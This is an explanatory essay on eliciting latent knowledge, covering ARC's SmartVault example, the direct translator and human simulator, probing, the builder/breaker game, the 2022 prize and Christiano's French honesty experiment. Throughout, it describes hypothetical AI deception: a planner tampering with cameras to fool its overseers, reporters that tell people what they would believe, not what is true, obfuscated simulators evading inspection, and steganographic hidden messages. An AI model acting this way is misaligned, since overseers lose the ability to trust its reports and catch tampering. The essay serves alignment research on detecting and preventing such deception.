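# Can experiments inform worst-case eliciting latent knowledge?

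## The vault, the two reporters and the worst case

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mainly theoretical research on making advanced AI safe. They wanted a training method that yields honest answers in every plausible situation, including situations with AI far stronger than any that existed then. ARC looked for this method on paper, while other researchers ran experiments on real neural networks. People in the field still disagree about how far those experiments bear on the problem as ARC posed it.

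### The SmartVault

ARC's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors, locks and traps. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted video gets a good rating.

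The ratings depend on images, not on the diamond itself, and some action sequences produce good images by interfering with the camera. In the version that Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives lay readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and steals the diamond. The predicted video is as good as it would be with the diamond on its pedestal, so the ratings don't steer the planner away from such plans and may even lead it to favour them. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to rely on it. A better planner may defeat those cameras too, leaving the owner in an arms race with his own security system.

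The predictor has the information missing from the camera images, so the problem is not just bad cameras. To predict a steady picture of a diamond after the thief has left with it, the network must somehow take the photograph into account, or it would have predicted an empty pedestal. ARC has no formal definition of "knows" and relies on informal signs, chiefly that some feature of the network's computation tracks the fact in question and that this tracking partly explains why the predictions are right. ARC also limits itself to plain questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". In the discussion under Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra explains that the thief may use technology no human could follow, as long as the outcome, a missing diamond, is something a human understands.

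### Two reporters with the same loss

The obvious remedy is to question the predictor, and ARC proposes doing so through a second output called the reporter. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Training it requires examples with correct answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. The trainers therefore let a weak AI, whose actions an observer can follow, run the vault, and they label what happened, including any clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then adjusts the reporter in small steps to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

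That may happen, but two quite different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks through those points for a diamond and answers based on what it finds. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, and answers with that.

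| Situation | What the camera shows | Diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can an observer label it reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question: a thief grabs the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Easy question: the weak AI knocks the camera aside and the diamond drops out of a broken case | Camera swings, diamond falls out of its case | No longer on the pedestal | No | No | Yes |
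| Hard question: a long series of unintelligible actions, after which the diamond is still in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tampering: a photograph covers the lens | Diamond | No | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and an observer who labels that row from the video and the actions gets it wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider a fix in which a trusted person operates the vault, stages the tampering herself and labels the result correctly, so that a reporter that imitates the deceived observer is penalized. But another bad reporter, which still reasons only with human concepts but checks for every trick a human operator might think of, would do as well as the direct translator on all the operator's examples. It would still miss tampering that depends on knowledge no human has.

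The argument can be put in a line of algebra. Write x for a situation together with a question about it, h(x) for the answer a human would give, and t(x) for the answer that follows from the predictor's internal state. A reporter r trained on N labelled examples has the loss

L(r) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(r(xᵢ), h(xᵢ)),

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. The human simulator is the reporter r = h and the direct translator is r = t. If the trainers label only situations that both they and the predictor get right, then t(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ) for every example, each term of the sum is the same for both, and L(t) = L(h). More examples of the same kind add more equal terms. As Astral Codex Ten puts the point, a million cases in which the diamond is safe and people approve cannot separate "the diamond is safe" from "people think the diamond is safe". If the trainers make even one mistake the position is worse,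 since the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator pays a penalty for being right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem. Its example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well, but they give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers any training method that rewards only the answers and does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can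 learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system the method produces is a simulator.

The result is qualified with "may", and it assumes indifference. Real gradient descent probably finds some solutions more readily than others, and which of the two reporters it finds more readily in a given network is an empirical question that the algebra does not settle. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes what ARC calls ontology mismatch, where the predictor models the world with concepts that do not line up with human ones. ARC considers that case a central part of the difficulty.

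### Activations, probes and AUROC

The answers alone cannot separate the two reporters, so a natural next step is to look inside the network. For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Any information the predictor has about the photograph on the lens must be somewhere in those numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. In the notation of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a model f turns an input x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps that representation to some property z, such as whether a sentence is true. Most probes in this field are linear. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage, has a typical formula:

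s(x) = w · h(x)/κ + b.

Here h(x) is the list of activations at one layer, κ is a fixed scale, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that s is high for falsehoods and low for everything else. It does not change the language model.

A probe is in effect a very small reporter. It reads the model's internal state and answers one fixed question, and it can give the right answer even when the model's output is false. ELK and probing are now so closely linked that *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes ELK as a search for patterns in activations that point to the truth. The paper describes the main difficulty as finding patterns that still hold for questions whose answers nobody can verify.

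Probes face a smaller version of the ambiguity between the two reporters. A network that has learned from human writing may well represent both what is true and what people would say, and if the two agree on all the probe's training examples, the labels do not determine which one the probe has found. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example, in which the true answer and the answer expected of the model were the same in all the probe's training examples and opposite in the test. Belinkov cautions more generally that recovering information from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, and that probes recover a surprising amount even from networks with random weights.

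The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe for truth scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.6 and 0.2. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, failing only on 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly backwards, so reversing its scores would separate the classes well. Because the AUROC is an average over pairs from one test set, a probe can reach 0.999 on thousands of ordinary cases and still get the one case of a covered lens wrong.

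### What "worst case" means

In *My research methodology*, Christiano set out the standard that ARC applies. He looks for training methods that have a competitive cost and for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they lead to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. For ELK, this means finding a method that gets a system to report what it knows, however training has shaped it internally. One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, and the failure must be consistent with what is known about the world but need not be probable. ARC tests proposals against imaginary predictors far tidier than any real network, and says that the method is not allowed to fail on them "regardless of how likely that is". ARC's research game between a "builder" and a "breaker" has detailed rules for what counts as a failure.

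The worst-case standard differs from two more familiar ones. A method works in practice if it gives good results on the models people actually train, with the data they have. It works on average if its expected error over some range of cases is small. A reporter that answers wrongly about one action sequence in a million has a very low average error, and years of ordinary use might never reveal the mistake. But the planner in the vault searches for action sequences that score well, rather than drawing them at random. Once the reporter's approval is part of the score, a strong search could find a sequence that fakes the diamond and that the reporter wrongly approves.

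That argument justifies a worst-case attitude towards the planner, but not obviously towards gradient descent, and Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns against conflating the two. A misaligned system looks for gaps in its overseers' checks, so closing most of them achieves little. Gradient descent does not search for bad models, so if half the models it might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. On this view, how often training produces a human simulator matters much more than whether it could produce one.

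ARC has other reasons for being strict here too. One, which Shlegeris describes, comes from cryptography. Designers of codes assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is rarely so, because a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones, while the reverse does not hold. Christiano and colleagues also fear that a method that works for AI at about human level may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find a replacement, and that the systems needed to study the failure may not exist until the danger is close. They also think that working on paper is faster, since they can rule out many proposals in the time it takes to implement one. Even the standard's proponents are unsure whether any method can meet it. Christiano put the chance of finding one that seems to, for alignment in general, at 25 to 50 per cent.

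### A failed test and a passed test

The worst-case claim is that, in every plausible situation, the method yields a reporter that gives no clearly wrong answer. An experiment on today's models tests only one or a few of these situations. If the method fails in one of them, the claim is false, and nobody can call the situation implausible, because it has happened. If the method succeeds, the experiment doesn't show that it would succeed in the others, including those that involve systems nobody can build yet.

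ARC's later work is stricter about generalising from samples than ordinary statistics is. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of the Alignment Research Center's researchers, says that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs does not justify concluding that the average loss is low, though a statistician would normally accept that inference within a margin of error. The overview rejects it because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to look good to the people checking it, quite possibly to the point of fooling them.

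The asymmetry between failed and passed tests is real but easy to overstate. A failed test may discredit only one implementation, with too few examples or a probe on the wrong layer, and if the model never knew the answer, there was nothing to elicit. A passed test may bear on what belongs in S. Suppose networks of many kinds and sizes all stored the truth in a form that a simple reporter picks up before it picks up human opinion. A story in which the next network does otherwise would still be possible, but anyone proposing it would need to explain what had changed.

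Christiano also sees a role for experiments. He expects a good theoretical proposal to depend on measurements of, for example, how easily models learn a certain task or how much extra computation the method needs, and he expects tests to reveal unforeseen failures. He also thought it about as likely as not that no large theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, which was one reason he wanted theoretical and empirical research to proceed together.

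## Rejecting a proposal on paper: ARC's builder and breaker

ARC applies its worst-case standard through a game in which a builder proposes training methods and a breaker looks for situations in which they fail. One researcher can play both roles, and nobody trains a network. The rules determine what counts against a proposal and what counts against an objection to it, so they affect the value of experiments.

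### A round of the game

Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the people who label the data might think. The builder says which reporter she hopes to get in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. Finally, the builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. She can ask the breaker for more detail, point out inconsistencies, or argue that training would find the good reporter. If she succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, she needs a new strategy.

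The builder and the breaker both leave details vague. The builder usually starts with a rough idea, such as labelling only the cases people are sure about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy based on it. If the breaker can't, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. The rule is that either of them could be more precise if it mattered, as a mathematician could formalise an informal proof. ARC hopes to end up with either a strategy that nobody can break, which would then be ready for practical tests, or a case so hard that it casts doubt on whether ELK has a solution.

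A failure counts only if the breaker can argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows this. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms. An answer is unambiguously wrong only if the question concerns something concrete and the situation is a central example of its kind. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but a thief exchanging its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not. It is clearest that the model knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but answers that the event did not happen.

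These tests exclude many strange cases. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks him for a random number. A reporter that attributes the answer to chance has not failed, because people use "chance" to cover everything they don't understand about neurons. But if a machine has replaced Bob's memory and makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, "he learned it at school" is plainly wrong. The Alignment Research Center concedes in the discussion under its report that it has no precise definition of "no ambiguity". It trusts its concepts more to judge a particular counterexample than to state a general rule.

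The tests define a wrong answer strictly, but the breaker is free to choose the world in which the model gives it. In most of ARC's cases the predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes are variables, such as the voltage on a wire, and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The net also includes probabilities, which the predictor uses to infer the unobserved nodes from the observed ones. The people have a Bayes net too, with nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". The direct translator fills in the human nodes from the predictor's whole net, while the human simulator uses only the actions and the video.

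Some cases fit on one line. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay from within ARC, has an example with two cameras. Let d mean that the diamond is there, and let h₁ and h₂ mean that someone has hacked the first or the second camera. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

x = d or h₁, y = d or h₂.

The honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" is d, while someone who trusts the cameras would answer "x and y". Suppose that one hack, h, affects both cameras, so that x = d or h and y = d or h. The formulas treat d and h alike, so no method could tell from them which one is the diamond. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* recommends returning to the real situation at this point and asking what structure the small model has left out.

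### From easy labels to ontology mismatch

The 2021 report begins with two familiar strategies, training on easy questions and having a trusted person operate the vault and label the results. The operator has an advantage over an observer because she knows what to look for. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and bases her plan on flaw 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and wrongly concludes that all is well.

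The bad reporter that knows every human trick checks for all hundred flaws. On the operator's examples, it is wrong only where the predictor itself has missed the trick, and the direct translator is wrong there too. The two reporters differ only when the vault's AI uses a trick no human knows, such as corrupting the camera's memory by exploiting an undiscovered fact about transistors.

If the problem is that people know too little, AI assistants could help them run experiments, weigh arguments and learn more. Christiano and colleagues grant that such assistants would be honest and competent, and object only to the amount of computation required. Gradient descent and human science acquire knowledge in different ways, so the same amount of computation may not produce the same knowledge in both. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far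 less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that uses only slightly more computation than training the AI without safeguards. Within that limit, people may still know less than the predictor, and a reporter that reasons as well as possible with the concepts people have acquired would pass every check.

This counterexample assumes that gradient descent can learn things that groups of people doing science cannot, and its proponents acknowledge this. They would accept a builder showing that such groups can learn whatever gradient descent can, as a legitimate move. But they don't see how she could show this against a breaker who answers "no" every time she asks whether people could have discovered a given fact in a given way.

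The builder's last attempt at better labels is imitative generalization, which lets people adopt the results of gradient descent directly. A search procedure looks for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. If the improved net still has a node for the diamond, people can use it to label even the most sophisticated tampering. The breaker supposes that the best net has dropped all the familiar nodes. People would then have an excellent model of the video but no idea where in it to find the diamond, which is an extreme case of ontology mismatch. ARC compares this to receiving the source code of our universe from the aliens who run it and still having to find out which parts of the code are people.

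ARC does not regard this as hopeless. It thinks people might find the right correspondence within a few years, and that the answer might be obvious once found. But ARC has not described how people would recognise it for every net a breaker might propose. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that real networks are like the breaker's. They see some structures they recognise in large language models and many they don't, and they think the models might reason mostly in human concepts. They could not say whether ontology mismatch made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

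### How improbable may a counterexample be?

Christiano and colleagues defend using the Bayes net as a counterexample, even if such a predictor is unlikely, because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* similarly claims only that the failures it describes are possible. It does not estimate their probability, and it leaves it to the builder to show that a concern is impossible.

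Its cases are therefore far-fetched. In one, the builder hopes to detect hidden tampering by its similarity to clumsier tampering that people can see. The breaker imagines an AI that first records a mathematical fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the AI's power if its actions don't match. Any slightly altered version of the plan then leads to no tampering, so there is no similar tampering to compare the original with.

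In another case, the builder has an AI search for a short experiment that would expose tampering. The AI might tamper with the room itself to fake alarming evidence, so the builder counts a state as suspicious only if exposing it takes fewer steps than corrupting an untampered room. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo, so tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps. After 200 steps of tampering, N is 10 and the test works. After more than 1,100 steps, N is above 100, and the test fails because exposing the tampering takes more steps than corrupting an untampered room. The test therefore misses the most heavily tampered states.

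*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, slightly overstates the rule when it describes any counterexample as fair game, "no matter how improbable". ARC excludes some possible cases, such as a reporter that answers every question correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". Logic and physics allow such a reporter, but Christiano and colleagues leave it out because they expect realistic regularization, the pressure towards simple solutions in training, to prevent it.

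In *My research methodology*, Christiano drops a story when it contradicts something clear about reality. For example, he had imagined a predictor that simulates the world atom by atom, as a case against imitative generalization. He discarded the story as inconsistent because the computer would be part of the world it was simulating in full detail, though the difficulty returned with a predictor whose concepts are only lower-level than ours, or more alien. He also dismisses stories that depend on the model being too weak to use language or to understand roughly what people want. When every algorithm he can think of looks doomed, he may add an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. One such assumption is "strategy stealing", roughly that an AI can gather resources and keep options open for people while keeping them safe.

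The breaker may use any story that nobody can show to conflict with known facts or the players' agreed assumptions. Experiments can matter here because they can add to the known facts. But the builder needs facts that apply to the breaker's imaginary predictor, and a measurement on an existing network applies to it only if there is a reason to expect the two to be similar.

### Penalties and strange correlations

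Since labels can't distinguish the two reporters, the builder adds a penalty to the loss based on how they work internally. The penalty should be higher for the human simulator than for the direct translator. The 2021 report describes several such penalties, and the breaker counters each with a different assumption about the predictor or human reasoning.

| What the builder penalises | Why the human simulator should lose | What the breaker supposes |
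|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It contains a whole model of human beliefs, where a translator needs only a dictionary | The predictor is so large and alien that the dictionary is longer than the model |
| Computing time | It has to reason through the human net for each question | That reasoning is easy, and a translator has to consult much of a huge predictor |
| Reliance on late results | It waits for the finished video, but the predictor works out the theft earlier | The predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true |
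| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, so it would suit many predictors | The predictor has a short description, which a bad reporter can memorise and check |
| Inconsistency across situations | It treats each situation separately | A cheap way of appearing consistent exists |

The Game of Life gives a concrete example of some of these suppositions. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and patterns of cells can behave like moving objects. If the predictor represents the grid as cells and people think in objects, the direct translator must store each object's whole pattern, which takes space proportional to the number of cells. A description of how the objects behave grows more slowly with their size. For large enough objects, describing what people believe therefore takes less space than translating.

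In the counterexample to penalising late results, a thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can infer that people will go on believing the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument for "the diamond is there or people will think so", but it then gives the wrong answer.

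Christiano and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with an example called "strange correlations". A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over some range of situations, there is a 1 per cent chance that the vault stops him and a 1 per cent chance that it tampers with the camera to make it look as if nothing happened. In some of these situations, the vault's actions have a harmless-looking property X, such as reading one memory location again and again. The predictor accounts for the fact that this can corrupt the camera, and puts the chance of tampering given X at 49 per cent. People can notice X but don't see why it matters, so they leave the chance at 1 per cent. The predictor therefore predicts a safe-looking diamond in about 50 per cent of the situations with X, while people would expect one in about 2 per cent.

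The human simulator uses the predictor's videos and the human interpretation of them. When a video shows the diamond in place, a person thinks that the vault stopped the robber or that it tampered with the camera, and finds the two equally likely. The simulator sees such a video half the time, so on average it reports a 25 per cent chance of each. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. A person would put the chance of both, given a safe-looking video, at about 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5 per cent, and halving this gives 0.25 per cent. (ARC prints 0.5 per cent, apparently without the halving, but the argument works with either figure.)

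| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | about 25% | 49% |
| The vault stopped the robber | about 25% | 1% |
| Both | about 0.25% | about 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

The human simulator's answers imply that tampering and successful defence almost never occur together, though nothing in the vault explains why. The direct translator's answers show no such pattern. In a real vault the two events might not be quite independent, but whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability to safe-looking videos than people would, the correlation is more negative in the simulator's answers than in the translator's. A trainer could tabulate the reporter's answers over many situations and penalise the pattern.

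The breaker now proposes a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that the trainer might find suspicious, and adjusts the answers to hide them. To adjust them in the right direction, it must know whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a safe-looking diamond given X. The obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on many situations with X. If the predictor is enormous, this takes so much computation that the bad reporter loses its speed advantage.

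The breaker responds with a third model, larger than the human net but much smaller than the predictor. If the human net has N nodes, this model might have 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. Where the model's answers differ from people's, the model's are probably right, so the reporter can use them to find the direction of people's mistakes. Using the model a thousand times would involve 2,000N nodes. A direct translator that had to read even a thousandth of the predictor would need a billion N, 500,000 times as many.

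This works only if such a model exists. Knowledge must grow gradually enough with model size that a model slightly bigger than the human one already captures which way people are wrong about X. If only a model close to the full predictor captured the fact that X was dangerous, the cheat would need too large a model. The rules of the game don't settle which is the case. Researchers could study a version of this premise by training predictors of many sizes and checking which of them detect a given human mistake. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and they leave open that some check of this kind gives the direct translator a large advantage.

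### The 2022 prize

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if it did not solve the problem. To defeat such a strategy, the breaker would have to specify something new about the test case. In the test case described by the combined counterexamples, the predictor's net is arbitrarily larger than the human net but has a shorter description, and translating even one human concept means reading a constant fraction of the predictor's net. Inference in the human net is easy. After some kinds of tampering, no further action reveals that anything is wrong. Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted one another.

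The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

One group of proposals tried to detect the human simulator by looking for a model of a person inside it, since a reporter that works out what a person would believe must contain some such model. The trainers could give the reporter's activations to a second network and see how well it learns to predict other human behaviour, such as how uncertain people say they are. If the second network learns this easily, the reporter is probably a human simulator and gets a penalty. Another version measures how much the reporter has to be changed before it predicts people well.

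The breaker's reply is an obfuscated human simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but inspecting its inner workings is useless. The Alignment Research Center notes that experts widely consider a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, to be possible. If a reporter had this protection, the second network could only ask it questions. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the concrete proposals. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but if the direct translator is long and slow enough, the scrambled simulator is still the shorter and faster of the two. It fits the labels and does badly on the extra test, as the trainers want. Unscrambling it can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the penalty no longer separates the two reporters.

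ARC argues only that the training objective would not score the direct translator better than such a reporter, not that gradient descent would produce one. The worry is less far-fetched than the cryptography makes it sound, because the objective rewards any small change that makes the simulator harder to reuse. Experiments could test how far ordinary training would go in that direction, but in ARC's game a proposal can be rejected without that evidence.

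The proposals in this group received honorable mentions at most. ARC explained how it separated mentions from prizes most clearly for another group, which rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. A bad reporter can earn that reward through steganography, hiding a message in innocent text. It can encode the message in its choice of wording or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't judge. ARC thinks such channels are essentially always available, so the objection requires no substantial assumptions, and a proposal that failed because of it got only a mention.

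Other entrants closed these channels by allowing only a few answers and requiring the answers to fit together. The reporter must then hide its message in its choice among complete, coherent stories about the world. This requires details that nothing else determines, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and an efficient way to encode information in them. The Alignment Research Center called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and gave these proposals prizes, although it still considered them broken.

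The judges thus graded counterexamples by how much they had to assume, even though a single possible case is enough to reject a proposal in this game. By this measure, a builder makes progress by forcing the breaker to assume more, and some of those assumptions are about things people can observe in a network. Sam Marks's prize-winning proposal about continuity is an example. In a series of imagined thefts, the robber puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then abruptly switches to "safe". Marks would penalise reporters that change their answers sharply when the predictor's internal state has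 hardly changed.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences, so that inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what the state describes. Researchers can check whether a particular network stores facts this way. Finding that it doesn't would weaken the case for the counterexample but wouldn't rule it out.

### When is a failure story good enough?

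In the comments on *My research methodology*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. His example was iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI assistants and a new AI learns from the result. Critics had said early on that it would fail at some tasks, such as translating between two languages with helpers who each know only one. Christiano's later objection seemed to Shah like a clearer and more general version of the same complaint, so he asked what had changed.

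Christiano replied that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", so his bar is low. He doubted there had ever been a time when he couldn't tell a story about how amplification might fail, except perhaps briefly while he was writing up an early design. He still thought until mid-2017 that something like it might work without too many big changes, partly because he hoped the learning could happen inside the amplification process. By early 2018 he had concluded that it needed fundamentally new ingredients, though he sees no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. He seems to use the low bar to judge whether a method is finished, but to base the decision to abandon it on whether the flaw looks repairable.

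Another commenter asked where Christiano's standard lay on a five-level scale. At the middle level, a researcher is satisfied when hard thinking turns up no plausible failure, and one level up, when it turns up none that is logically and physically possible. Christiano did not regard these two levels as very different, and said there was no need to draw the line firmly as long as the most plausible remaining failure became less plausible over time. The top level requires an explicit argument, from concrete and highly likely premises, that the scheme won't fail. He expected experiments to replace theory to a greater extent the further one went in that direction.

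Within ARC, too, rejecting an algorithm because of a failure story "requires a lot of judgment of what counts as 'plausible'", according to *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which recommends small formal cases for that reason. Its example of a strategy that is hard to judge on paper is the first one, training a model on what a human would say and hoping that it generalises well. The essay calls most of the proposals in the 2021 report "potshots", each worth trying because one of them might have worked.

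A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* thinks the game itself distorts this judgement, because each accepted counterexample makes researchers plan around one more speculative danger, until they are left with a small, contorted set of possible solutions. If a network has already learned from large amounts of human data and trainers now reward it for approaching a diamond, the concepts active in the network at the time determine whether it comes to pursue diamonds or to model the process that rewards it. The commenter would respond to the breaker by asking which training settings lead to which result, and believes experiments could already narrow this down a good deal. The reply is that the builder can make that argument within the game.

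How much such an argument achieves depends on what the builder claims. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* also describes a probabilistic version, in which the builder claims only that failure is unlikely, and the breaker tries to show that his counterexample and others like it are together too probable to ignore. In that version, the builder can cite how often training produced a bad reporter. In ARC's version, a low failure rate isn't enough, and she has to show that the breaker's scenario can't happen or persuade him to exclude it by assumption.

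## Christiano's 2021 plan to test whether honesty generalizes

Christiano, the main author of the worst-case method, also asked for experiments on real networks. His *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* was out by late July 2021, months before the report on the SmartVault. It proposes testing the hope behind the builder's first strategy, that a model which learns to answer honestly where people can check will stay honest where they can't. In theory the human simulator is enough to defeat that strategy, but Christiano wanted to know what an actual model would do. He knew of nobody planning such work, so he offered the idea to anyone who wanted to take it up.

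### English questions about French sentences

The proposal starts from a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text without a large set of translations. Trainers then teach it to answer English questions about French sentences, such as what a word means in context or how the speaker feels. The model must already understand a good deal of French to predict how French sentences continue. Christiano saw an analogy with people wanting to question an AI about superhuman knowledge it has built up by making predictions.

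Christiano divides the model's knowledge of French into a few categories. Suppose the trainers can look up grammar in a textbook and literal meanings in a dictionary, but can't judge tone. They train the model on questions about grammar and literal meanings and then see how it answers questions about tone.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
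| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained, in the stronger version |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Unknown |

The experiment tests whether training on the other cells also gives the right result in the last one. Christiano got this picture from a talk by the machine-learning researcher John Schulman, who suggested that generalization may be more likely when a model only has to fill in a missing cell of a grid.

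Suppose a waiter in a French story drops a tray of glasses and a colleague remarks "Quel génie!" The dictionary gives "what a genius", so the trainers would take the remark for praise. A model that predicts the waiter's angry reply has detected the mockery. Asked about the colleague's tone, a direct translator would answer "mocking", while a human simulator would wrongly answer "admiring". The case resembles the covered camera lens, except that any bilingual person can tell which answer is right.

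Bilingual people can therefore supervise the whole experiment. During training they supply answers about grammar and definitions only, and at the end they grade the model's answers about tone. Christiano advises against comparing the model's score on tone with its score on grammar, since one subject may simply be harder. He would rather compare two models on the same subject, one trained on it and one for which it was held out. If, for example, the model trained on tone answers 80 per cent of the questions about tone correctly and the other answers 65 per cent, the 15-point gap is the accuracy lost by being unable to check tone. Some of that gap may not be a failure to report knowledge, because training on tone also teaches the first model new things about tone.

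Most research on generalization tests whether a model can still perform a task in unfamiliar conditions. Christiano chose a case in which the model already has the ability, because it still predicts French text well whatever the tone. His plan tests whether the model will still report that knowledge in English.

He also wanted only three to five categories of questions, because he pictured the real problem as having only a few. People can answer the first kind quickly and the second with careful thought. On the third, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on the fourth, people never get the right answer. Trainers could supervise the first three but would have to rely on generalization for the fourth. Machine learning usually generalizes best from many similar examples, but trainers can't collect a thousand examples of moving from one kind of question to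 the next.

Christiano doubted that grammar, definitions and tone were the best division. Trainers could instead supervise questions about German and Spanish and test French, supervise sentences at school reading levels and test college-level ones, or supervise fiction and news and test informal dialogue. If honesty generalized in one of these cases but not another, he thought it would be valuable to find out why.

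### Training for plausible answers

Christiano guessed that training on two columns alone would not work. He thought it would be much more likely to work if the trainers also rewarded plausible answers in the third column, because people who can't judge an answer may still know what kind of answer they want. For example, trainers who ask whether the author is angry or sad can see that the reply "'en colère' means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question, while a reply that the word "fin" suggests sadness is the right kind of answer, whether or not it is true.

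This training removes models that fail completely on the new questions. The remaining models either tell the truth about tone or have learned to make up convincing answers. Since training has forced them to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth everywhere may be the easiest policy to learn. Trainers can add stricter checks, such as comparing answers about the same French construction in several contexts or penalising a claimed tone that fits badly with the literal meaning.

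In the story of the waiter, the last check would count against the right answer, because the mocking meaning contradicts the dictionary. If the trainers enforced this check strictly, they would be teaching the model to say what they already believed. Plausibility training therefore helps only when the trainers would accept the truth as plausible. As with the consistency penalties in the ELK report, there might also be an easy way to appear consistent, and the French experiment could measure how easy it is for one network.

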